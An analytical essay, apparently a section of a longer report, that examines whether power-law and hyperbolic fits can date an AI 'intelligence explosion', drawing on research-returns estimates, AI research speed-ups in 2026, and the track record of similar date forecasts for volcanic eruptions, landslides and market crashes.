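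The AI 2027 scenario fits data on real work much less well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as long as Google's. For extrapolations from METR's tests, the ratios were 33 and 41. A constant ratio would not change the blow-up date, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implies. Growth also depends on whether models can write out their reasoning. When they can't, horizons are only about three minutes and have doubled roughly once a year since 2019, according to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

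### Dates at the edge of the search

A half-joking exercise from February 2026 exposes a fault that serious fits can share. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and announced a date in 2034, with a countdown in milliseconds. The measures were scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys; the gaps between major model releases; the share of code written by the assistant Copilot; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Each curve had the form

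x = k / (t* − t) + c

This fixes the exponent at two and adds a constant. Pedersen tried many dates for t* and fitted k and c by computer for each one.

Only the count of papers had a best date. For the others, the fit got better the further away the date was, so the "singularity" landed wherever the search stopped. The reason is that a very distant hyperbola is almost a straight line over the years that have data. If the measurements lie on a line, no finite date is best, and a program told to search up to 2100 will return 2100. (Copilot's share had just two data points, which a hyperbola with any date can pass through exactly.)

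Pedersen noticed this and used only the papers to set the date. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, he corrected them and the date did not change, because MMLU had never influenced it. He concluded that human excitement about AI was heading for infinity while the machines improved at a steady pace. The claim about steady improvement goes too far, because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, and he had taken the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential growth. Picking the one series out of five that peaks also makes a chance result more likely.

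The same thing happens with the growth equation when p is free, except that the hyperbola approaches an exponential as its blow-up date moves further away. In the LessWrong post, the date moved half a year later with each step in q, and the author stopped at q = 5. A simple check is to widen the search range and rerun the fit. If the date moves out with the boundary, the data don't determine a blow-up date.

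### An infinite horizon without unlimited ability

Even if a fit passed that check and horizons really were heading for infinity, no ability would have to become infinite, according to Ord. He compares the time horizon to mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before something goes wrong. As a machine approaches perfect reliability, that time goes to infinity, while the share of jobs it completes only rises to 100%.

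A simple model shows how this works (own calculation). Let an AI system fail at a constant rate λ per hour of task length, so that it completes a task of h hours with probability e^(−λh). Its 50% horizon is then ln 2/λ. A 27-hour horizon means a failure rate of 2.6% an hour and 97.5% success on one-hour tasks. If λ now falls in a straight line and reaches zero after one year, the horizon is

27 / (1 − t) hours

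with t in years, a hyperbola with p = 2. After 11 months it is 324 hours, 12 times the starting value, and success on one-hour tasks has risen from 97.5% to 99.8%. A month later the horizon is infinite and success is 100%. If the failure rate instead halves every 3.6 months, the horizon grows exponentially and never blows up.

Ord compares an infinite time horizon to a singularity in the first mathematical description of a black hole. That description had a singularity at the event horizon, the black hole's outer boundary, which physicists found decades later to be a product of the coordinates. The singularity at the centre, by contrast, remained whatever coordinates they used. An infinite time horizon would likewise be a product of the chosen measure, since it disappears when one plots the success rate instead.

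METR's formula allows an infinite horizon even without perfect reliability. If success on one-hour tasks stays at 70%, the 50% horizon H is 2.3 hours when the slope b is 1, 5.4 hours when b is 0.5 and about 4,800 hours when b is 0.1 (own calculation). A system that solved 70% of tasks whatever their length would have an infinite 50% horizon and no 80% horizon. It would be useful on long tasks but would fail at 30% of short ones. The AI 2027 forecasters recognised a related problem with their own curve. METR's human testers also fail more often on longer tasks, so a superhuman AI could beat them at every length and still have a finite horizon.

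Perfect scores on these tasks also wouldn't show what a system can do elsewhere. Ord says the benchmark doesn't test learning on the job, learning from few examples or creativity. He adds that a horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work, so an infinite one wouldn't necessarily make AI research any faster. METR's latest round included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations for METR to use, and its staff considered none of them useful.

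## AI that does AI research: exponents derived from theory

The best reason to expect an exponent p above one is that AI systems may take over AI research, so that each improvement adds to the labour available for the next. Records from before that change can't be used to estimate p after it, so writers who take this possibility seriously derive p from a model of how research works, then try to measure the model's parameters.

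### From faster chips to a formula for p

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built an early model of this kind in 1985, which Ord retells. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose that AI researchers running on those computers take over the job of improving them. Once speed doubles, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take

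2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so 2^(1−p) = 1/2 and p = 2.

Hans Moravec, another computer scientist, later asked how fast the machines had to improve for this to work. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the waits are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years, and they add up to infinity. If it is n² times as fast, the waits are 2, 1/2, 2/9 … years, and they add up to 3.3 years (own calculation). Moravec found that the total is finite even if speed grows only slightly faster than n, so the machines don't need to improve exponentially.

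Both models assume that each generation takes the same amount of work. In reality faster chips have required more and more researchers. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in 1995 with a model of research that most recent writers on AI have adopted:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is software efficiency, the useful work AI does per unit of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall speed.

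The parameter λ, between zero and one, measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes." With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call "fishing out." With β = 0.5, the same researchers improve efficiency, A, at half the original proportional rate once A has quadrupled.

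If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent is 1−β and growth slows. Progress has still been fairly steady because the number of researchers grew. The growth rate is constant only when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of L, and the local exponent is then exactly one, whatever λ and β are. An exponent near one in past data is therefore compatible with almost any exponent after automation.

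Now let AI do the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available, C, times efficiency, so L = CA. With C fixed,

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ exceeds β. Solomonoff's model is the special case with no duplication (λ = 1) and no fishing out (β = 0). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a fixed human workforce gives p = 0.5 and an AI workforce gives p = 1.1.

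Ord calls this a labour explosion because A, the amount of work a chip does, grows while the AI's intelligence stays the same. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more.

Automation would also raise the initial growth rate. In its 2023 study of takeoff speeds, Open Philanthropy expected AI that matches professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. With λ = 0.6, ten times the labour makes progress about four times as fast. If efficiency had been tripling every year, the wait for a blow-up at p = 1.1 would fall from 9.1 years to 2.3 (own calculation). Such feedback can shorten takeoff considerably even without a blow-up. In the best-guess scenario of the study's simulation, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only people improve AI and about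 five if AI contributes too.

### What software research has returned

Researchers have mostly estimated the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Returns above one mean that λ exceeds β, so p is above one. But the ratio doesn't give p itself. Rearranging the formula gives

p = 1 + λ × (1 − 1/returns)

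so an analyst also needs λ, which is harder to measure.

Ege Erdil returned to the subject two years after his model of AI investment. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied software in several fields. Their best data came from computer chess, where they found returns of 0.825. Their 90% intervals elsewhere were very wide:

- 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision
- 0.5 to 3.7 for reinforcement learning
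- 1.3 to 6.9 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems
- 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above one.

Later work has leaned towards higher figures. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated returns for language models and other fields. It found a good chance of returns above one, but the estimates fell on both sides of that threshold, and Ho and Whitfill considered the data on both inputs and outputs very imperfect. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) modelled how far and how fast software would improve after AI had automated the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compared the published figures and added a new one.

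Tadepalli's estimate focuses on the computing needed to run AI models, because that determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. The computing needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. Pooling that with three estimates from model training gives a continuous growth rate for efficiency of 0.92 a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of about 0.86. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives returns of 1.07.

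The table converts the central estimates into exponents (own calculation), using 0.4 as the lower value of λ and 1 as the higher. The waits are based on efficiency tripling every year when AI takes over.

| Field | Source | Returns (range) | Exponent p | Wait for blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 0.79 to 0.92 | none |
| Running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 1.03 to 1.07 | 14 to 35 years |
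| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 1.07 to 1.17 | 5 to 14 years |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 1.08 to 1.21 | 4 to 11 years |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 1.19 to 1.47 | 2 to 5 years |

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4, with no central estimate. Most central estimates are above 1, but every range except that for language models extends to 1 or below. These figures don't settle whether p is above or below 1.

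These estimates also agree with one another more than independent ones would. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Even one set of results can support different conclusions. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, interprets the study by Erdil and colleagues as showing returns of about 1.25 for software. It combines this with λ = 0.4 to get β = 0.32, which makes p 1.08. The chess data alone would give an exponent below one.

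The method may also be biased upwards. Tadepalli divides one growth rate by another, which is simple and needs little data, but Erdil and colleagues found that this approach overestimates returns in computer chess, probably by a lot. With a central figure of 1.07, correcting even a small upward bias would remove the blow-up.

### Chips for experiments and work left to people

The derivation of p assumes that research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also run experiments, which need chips. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work that did not feed directly into a released model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, many of them might have no chips to test their ideas on.

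Suppose that research effort equals labour^a × experiments^(1−a), and that the computing for experiments is fixed. Then only the labour part grows with A, and

p = 1 + aλ − β

For p to exceed one, the returns must now exceed 1/a. As in the production function Erdil used, a is labour's share of spending if companies spend efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a = 1/3, the returns would have to exceed three, which is higher than every central estimate in the table (own calculation). If labour and experiments can't replace each other at all, extra labour soon achieves nothing and p falls to 1−β.

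A good reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a test that once occupied 100 chips needs only 50, the same cluster can run twice as many. The effective supply of experiments then rises in proportion to A, just as labour does, and the formula goes back to p = 1 + λ − β (own derivation). The reply works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same scientific size, but not if each new generation of models requires tests at a larger scale.

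The evidence doesn't decide between these cases. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing from changes in the relative prices of the two. Their results range from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call these results inconclusive, and also consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow along with training runs. Algorithms seem to have improved faster at large scale (about 2.5-fold a year) than at small scale (1.5-fold). This is some evidence against the reply, because small tests may miss much of what matters.

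People can also be a bottleneck if AI can do some parts of research but not others. Tadepalli models research as many tasks that complement one another. In this model, better AI gets more work out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A blow-up requires both to happen fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if AI only becomes able to do more kinds of tasks, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more of them.

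To measure the second effect, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in its test. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The estimated returns on this side were 3.45, well above one, but the range of 0.60 to 8.22 extends below it. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out experiments. The model is more useful for showing that efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of simulations, so the efficiency estimate of 1.07, only slightly above one, matters most.

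A bottleneck can also end an acceleration that has already begun. If AI can improve only a process that uses half of the computing in training, then by Amdahl's law overall efficiency can at most double (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts, and they think AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of training than others. During a spurt, the local exponent may be well above one.

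More chips would relieve the shortage, and better AI can help design them and increase the output that pays for them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026) model an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation spreads quickly enough.

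*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research group Forethought, gives rough odds that each loop can sustain acceleration by itself, at about 50% for software, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for chip production. If those odds are right, the loops most likely to have an exponent above one are also the slowest, because factories and new kinds of chip take years to build. The growth equation does not include these delays.

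### Acceleration without a blow-up date

Ord approaches the problem from the mathematical side. He asks whether the power law was a safe assumption in the first place. Let the speed of growth be any positive function of the level reached, dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all those steps:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the present level to infinity

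If this integral is finite, there is a blow-up date. For f(A) = kA^p, it is finite whenever p exceeds one, and its value is the usual formula for the time left. Under a power law, a growth rate that rises without limit therefore always leads to a blow-up date.

This isn't true of every function. Ord's example is

dA/dt = k A ln A

The growth rate, k ln A, keeps rising as A grows, so growth is superexponential. But the time A takes to grow is proportional to the integral of 1/(A ln A), which is ln(ln A). This has no upper limit, so A stays finite at every date and there is no singularity. Suppose A starts at 10 and k is ln 2 a year. After one year A is 100, after two it is 10^4, after three 10^8 and after four 10^16, so the number of digits roughly doubles every year.

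An analyst who assumed a power law would keep finding one anyway (own calculation). The local exponent p of this curve is 1 + 1/ln A, which is always above one. The time left is 1/((p−1)g), and since p−1 is 1/ln A and g is k ln A, the predicted blow-up is always 1/k years away, or 1.44 years in this example, whatever year the analyst calculates it. Meanwhile, the quantity would grow faster than most takeoff scenarios require.

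Such an equation could arise if researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to a power law because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the range of functions between exponential growth and a blow-up is narrow. Even mild duplication or fishing out could move the growth curve out of that range.

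Ord argues that returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up. The integral shows why, since any finite range of A adds only a finite time to the total. He suggests watching how the returns change over time, and how quickly and how far the feedback loop can shorten.

### Why the length of each round matters

A differential equation assumes that every gain feeds back at once. In practice an AI system has to help design its successor, and someone has to train and test that successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the time that one round takes the generation time. He proves that growth through such rounds has a blow-up date if and only if two conditions hold:

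- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains add up to infinity

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the times have a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish by some finite date, and A passes every finite level as long as the gains have no upper limit. A blow-up requires both conditions, so with a fixed generation time A stays finite at every date, however fast the gains grow from round to round.

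Generation times can shrink towards zero and still do so too slowly to meet the condition on time. In the next table, every round doubles A and the first takes 12 months (own calculation). The columns give A as a multiple of its starting value, counting only completed rounds.

| Generation time | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 12/n months for round n | 8 | 1,024 | 5 × 10^24 |
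| Halves each round, but never below 1 month | 32 | about 131,000 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Halves each round without limit | infinite | – | – |

The last row is Solomonoff's model with a faster start. In the row above it, the first four rounds also take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from those rounds alone. Yet when the quantity in the last row becomes infinite, the quantity in the row above has grown only 32-fold. From then on it grows exponentially, doubling every month. The quantity in the second row never becomes infinite either, even though its generation time has no lower limit, because 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + … has no finite sum.

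Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that improve AI take decades for a successor to today's chip-printing machines, months for better training methods, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so on their own they would soon run out of improvements. Eth and Davidson considered AI that keeps speeding up its own training, but did not suggest that it could do so indefinitely.

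He therefore expects any explosion to pass through phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, A levels off near some ceiling. That ceiling could be set by silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and may be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

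The local exponent in this story starts at one, rises above it, returns to one and then drops below it. If efficiency doubles every year at the start and every month once research is fully automated, and grows 100-fold in between, the local exponent averages 1 + ln 12/ln 100, or 1.54, over that transition. A forecaster who used this average at the end of the transition would expect a blow-up in under three months (own calculation). Efficiency would instead keep doubling every month, which would count as a takeoff by most definitions.

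As Ord himself points out, this argument is weak against a takeoff, though it is a strong reason not to read t* literally. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would happen every year with no change in the shape of the curve.

### Research speed-ups in 2026

AI already speeds up AI research, but how much is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected the evidence available by September 2026. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and in April Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's engineers each merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI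 reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures is an exponent. The exponent p depends on how much the speed-up increases when AI improves. A constant speed-up raises the growth rate once and leaves p unchanged.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how much research effort rises with AI ability, which they measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not shown any clear gain from AI coding tools. Spreading a fourfold gain over those 16 points gives about 9% more research effort per point. In their model, a self-sustaining acceleration needs 15% per point.

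The reason for the threshold is clearer in terms of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Sixteen points correspond to about a 12-fold increase in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume returns of one, so research effort would also have to rise 12-fold to keep growth from slowing. It rose at most fourfold, or roughly as A^0.56, so p is 1 − β + 0.56λ. That is 0.82 if λ and β are both 0.4, and 0.56 if both are one (own calculation).

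That result depends on uncertain inputs. With the returns of 1.89 that Ho and Whitfill found for language models, the same fourfold gain gives a p between 1.01 and 1.03. If the true gain is only twofold, p drops below one again (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, and an average over 16 points would not show this. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each would have added at least 17%, which is above the threshold.

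The doubling in the pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic appears to give a higher exponent. If effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year in the year and a half before October 2025 (3-fold from algorithms and 4.5-fold from training compute) and its growth rate then doubled, the local exponent is 1.15 and the blow-up date is in the summer of 2027. METR's range runs from a speed-up of 1.3 times, which gives an exponent of 1.07 and a date in 2030, to a speed-up of three times, which gives 1.19 and December 2026 (own calculation).

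Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if chips and staff stopped growing, whereas the record at Anthropic comes from a period when both were growing and AI companies were moving computing power into AI-assisted research. That shift can be fast, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows, but it can't continue indefinitely because the share of computing power used this way cannot exceed 100%. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore come from companies starting to use their existing AI in research.

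The AI Futures Project's November forecasts have the same gap. They rest mainly on an estimate of how much AI currently speeds up research, which helps to fix the growth rate at the start of a takeoff. To get an exponent, a forecaster would need to know the speed-up at two or more levels of AI ability, with computing and staff held constant, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence of this kind.

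## Eruptions, landslides and market crashes: forecasting dates with the same equation

Nobody can check a method for dating takeoffs against past takeoffs, because there haven't been any. Volcanoes erupt and slopes collapse often enough to allow such a check, and geologists have used the growth equation to forecast the dates of both since the 1980s. Some physicists have applied a closely related equation to market crashes. Forecasts for slopes can be accurate, but usually only in the last days or weeks before the collapse. The record for markets is harder to interpret and probably weaker.

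### Extending a line to zero

Rock that is about to break often deforms faster and faster and produces more and more small earthquakes. In 1988 the geologist Barry Voight proposed that this acceleration depends on a power of the current speed. If R is the speed of ground movement, or the number of earthquakes a day, then

dR/dt = K R^p

This is the growth equation with a rate in place of c. *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* (Bell, Naylor and colleagues, 2011) reports that observed exponents mostly lie between one and two. Forecasters often assume two. The rate then becomes infinite at t*, which they take as the time of failure. *Towards Landslide Predictions*, a study of two slopes, explains that this infinity marks the point at which slow creep turns into a free slide, not a literally infinite rate.

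With p = 2, the solution is 1/R = K(t* − t), the same kind of straight line that Yakovenko used for world population. A forecaster plots the inverse rate against time and extends the line to zero to find t*. Here is an invented example (own calculation).

| Day | Earthquakes a day | Inverse rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 0.060 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.040 |

The inverse rate falls by 0.02 every ten days, so it reaches zero on day 50. If the count on day 30 had been 22 instead of 25, the line that best fits the four points would reach zero on day 54.

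An error in the exponent distorts the forecast more. Suppose p is really 1.5 and the first and last counts are unchanged. The counts on days 10 and 20 would then be 13.0 and 17.5, which differ from those in the table by less than one earthquake a day, but the blow-up would come on day 82 (own calculation). The method therefore works much better if the forecaster knows the exponent from earlier failures.

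Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, used such lines, drawn after the eruptions, to show how two episodes of lava-dome growth at Mount St Helens and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt in Alaska might have been predicted.

### Dates that come out too early

For two decades people used the method this way without formally evaluating its forecasts. Bell and colleagues evaluated them using 1,000 simulated sequences of accelerating ground strain and earthquakes, all ending in failure on day 1,000. They made forecasts on days 750, 850 and 950. The errors shrank as failure approached, but the average forecast was too early each time. In every one of a set of 200 strain simulations, the standard method forecast too early a date throughout the last third of the record, even on the day of failure.

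The error comes from taking the inverse of the rate. Suppose the true rate is 4 earthquakes a day, but half the days have 2 and half have 6. The average inverse rate is then 0.33 instead of 0.25, or a third too high. When the true rate is 100 and the days are split between 90 and 110, the average inverse is only 1% too high (own calculation). Scatter therefore raises the early part of the line, where the rate is low, and barely changes the late part, so the line is too steep and reaches zero too soon.

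Bell and colleagues instead fitted the power law to the rates themselves, assuming a form of random scatter suited to each type of data. The average error fell to nearly zero and the forecasts varied much less. They then tried both methods on two laboratory experiments with sandstone and on the earthquakes before the eruption of Mount Etna in September 1989. For Etna, the standard method routinely gave a date that had already passed when the forecast was made. The new method's dates were closer but still consistently too early.

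Even these tests were easier than real forecasting, because both methods received the exponent in advance. For one of the sandstone experiments, the exponent came from the complete record, including the failure. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on events that have not yet happened. In a later project, *Real-time forecasting of sample failure in laboratory rock deformation experiments*, Bell, Main and colleagues noted that nobody had tested such signals in real time, even in controlled laboratory conditions.

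Chastin and Main (2003), in *Statistical analysis of daily seismic event rate*, found that Voight's equation describes earthquakes between eruptions as well as it describes those before them, so a good fit doesn't show that an eruption is coming. They concluded that the inverse-rate line can give only short-term forecasts.

### Replaying three landslides

Slopes are easier to measure, and some collapse dates calculated in hindsight look very accurate. For the 1963 Vaiont landslide in Italy, a straight line fitted to inverse velocity would have given the date more than ten days ahead. A model that includes friction would have predicted it to within about a day as early as 20 days ahead, according to *Towards Landslide Predictions*. But the other slope in that study, La Clapière in France, slowed down after 1988 instead of collapsing.

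Real slopes also tend to move in bursts, which a smooth curve can't follow. *LPPLS*, a summary of work by Qinghua Lei and Didier Sornette, describes a model that adds oscillations to the power law. The oscillations are evenly spaced in ln(t* − t), so they become more frequent as failure approaches. Lei and Sornette fitted the model to 109 landslides, rockbursts, glacier breakoffs and eruptions, and it did much better than the plain power law. The outcomes of all 109 events were already known, and Lei and Sornette left advance forecasting to future work.

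Lei and Sornette (2026), in *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, have since taken a step in that direction by replaying three landslides, giving the model only the data available at each moment. The table shows when the model's blow-up dates settled down, meaning they stayed close together over several updates, and when the wider warning scheme, which uses two other indicators, would have turned red.

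| Slope | Collapse | Blow-up dates settled down | Red warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preonzo, Switzerland | 15 May 2012 | never fully | 6 days before |
| Veslemannen, Norway | 5 September 2019 | late August | about 3 weeks before |
| Stampa, Norway | 1 July 2023 | 29 June | the day before |

At Preonzo, the forecast dates were widely scattered in late April and loosely clustered from 5 May. They formed a sharp peak at the true time of collapse only on the last day. A narrow range of dates can also be wrong. At Stampa, some of the forecasts were already narrow a few days before the collapse, but they centred on a time just after the latest measurement and moved later as time passed.

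Lei and Sornette do not raise the warning level on the basis of blow-up dates alone, because the dates are more sensitive to noise and to the fitting procedure than the other two indicators, which track the distribution of slope speeds and detect extreme values. This is sensible, and because both have worked on such dates for years, their decision to use them only as supporting evidence is a reason to be cautious about them.

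We still don't know how often the dates would raise a false alarm. All three slopes eventually collapsed, so the replay didn't test the model on a slope that settles down for good. The operational warning system at Veslemannen, which relied on speed thresholds and expert judgement, issued 16 red alarms between 2014 and 2019. People evacuated repeatedly, and the slope failed only after the last alarm. These alarms show how often a slope can speed up and then stop, although they weren't predictions of a blow-up date.

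One way to avoid such dates is to wait for movement to accelerate before forecasting. *When is a rock slope going to fail?* describes the Hochvogel, an Alpine summit where a wide crack separates at least 200,000 cubic metres of unstable rock from the rest. The researchers who monitor the rock say they can't predict when it will fall until a sustained acceleration begins, and their method calculates the remaining time only after detecting one. In tests on past collapses, the forecasts were very uncertain at first and became less so as the collapse approached. Leinauer, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards prospective failure time forecasting of slope failures*, call this change from unstable to converging forecasts the most essential pattern in their results.

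### Sealed forecasts of market crashes

Sornette and his colleagues have applied the oscillating power law to asset prices as well. They argue that traders imitate one another, so that rising prices attract buyers and push the growth rate up. If P is the price, their curve is

ln P = A + B(t* − t)^m + C(t* − t)^m cos[ω ln(t* − t) + φ]

When m is between zero and one, the price is still finite at t* but its growth rate is infinite. So if we ignore the oscillations, the growth rate, rather than the price, follows the growth equation. The bubble is most likely to end at t*, either in a crash or by just levelling off.

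To answer the charge that it had picked its successes afterwards, the group published a digital fingerprint of each forecast document, which would expose any later change, and released the documents about six months later. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) began with four assets. The windows below are the ones the group gave a 60% probability.

| Asset | Window for the end of the bubble | What happened |
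|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | growth stopped around then; an 11% fall came later |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | growth had slowed from 20% to 9% a year before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | a 13% fall over 68 days |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | a 12% fall, then a strong recovery |

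The group counted Brazil and gold as successes and cotton as a partial success or failure. It conceded that the bond bubble had ended before the forecast. Sealing the forecasts was an improvement on fitting old crashes, but the outcomes are hard to score because the group had not defined success in advance. The 90% window for gold covered almost eleven months, and cotton had fallen by similar amounts several times in the previous year. The group also hadn't worked out how often forecasts with such windows would succeed by chance.

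A larger round followed in November 2010. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, gave windows for 25 assets and later graded them on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". At least 15 windows got the best grade and at least three got the worst. About 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of the last price in the analysis, so most of the results depend on a single market-wide fall and don't count as separate tests.

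*Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) reports that the group had also made successful earlier forecasts, of the July 2008 peak in the oil price and the August 2009 fall in Shanghai shares. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (2009) acknowledges that a well-publicised 2002 prediction about the US market failed. The group argues that this forecast extended the pattern of a falling market, which is a different task from dating the end of a bubble. The distinction is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the group had drawn it before the forecast failed.

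The strongest statistical claim comes from *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, a retrospective study of 1980 to 1999. It counts nine alarms, of which five to seven were correct, and at least one large fall that the method missed. Dividing the period into 120 two-month intervals with six crashes, it puts the probability of getting five hits in nine alarms by chance at about 4 in a million. That calculation assumes nobody adjusted the rules after seeing the crashes. It also doesn't test the predicted dates, because an alarm counted as correct even if t* was wrong.

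The same study points out that a crash forecast, unlike a landslide forecast, can affect whether the event happens. If everyone believes the forecast, they may sell and cause the crash, and if only some people believe it, their selling may deflate the bubble enough to prevent one.

### Why many crash dates fit equally well

*Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (Brée, Challet and Peirano, 2010) explains why the crash date, t*, is so hard to determine. The curve has seven adjustable parameters. Changing some combinations of them quickly worsens the fit, while changing others barely affects it. For the Hong Kong share index before the 1987 crash, the fit was more than a billion times as sensitive to the most important combination as to the least important. The fit is insensitive to the crash date because small changes in the timing of the oscillations can compensate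 for a different t*. Adding or removing a single price can therefore change the estimated date a great deal, or even determine whether the fit indicates a bubble at all.

They then tested the method on 1,000 artificial price series that followed the curve, with as much noise as the 1987 data. The average estimated date was correct from about 60 trading days before the crash. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the time left. Ten weeks before the crash, the 95% range would run from that day to 20 weeks later. They chose the 1987 crash because the curve fits it better than other crashes, so real forecasts should do worse.

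As with the growth equation, the error in the predicted date is proportional to the time left until the crash, so it shrinks in days as the crash approaches even if the percentage error stays the same. When Brée and colleagues dropped the oscillations and fitted the equation to real prices, the predicted dates became slightly less precise. They attribute the imprecision to fitting noisy data with a function that goes to infinity.

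They also doubt the date ranges that forecasters publish. Forecasters usually refit the curve with different starting and ending dates and report the spread of t*. The spread shows that the date is unstable, but it need not equal the real uncertainty, and the published ranges were narrower than the ideal case allows.

Loose definitions of a crash make the forecasting record look even better. One study claimed that all five bubbles it had found in US shares between 1950 and 2008 came before well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks and found 12, only two of which were among the five crashes the study had cited.

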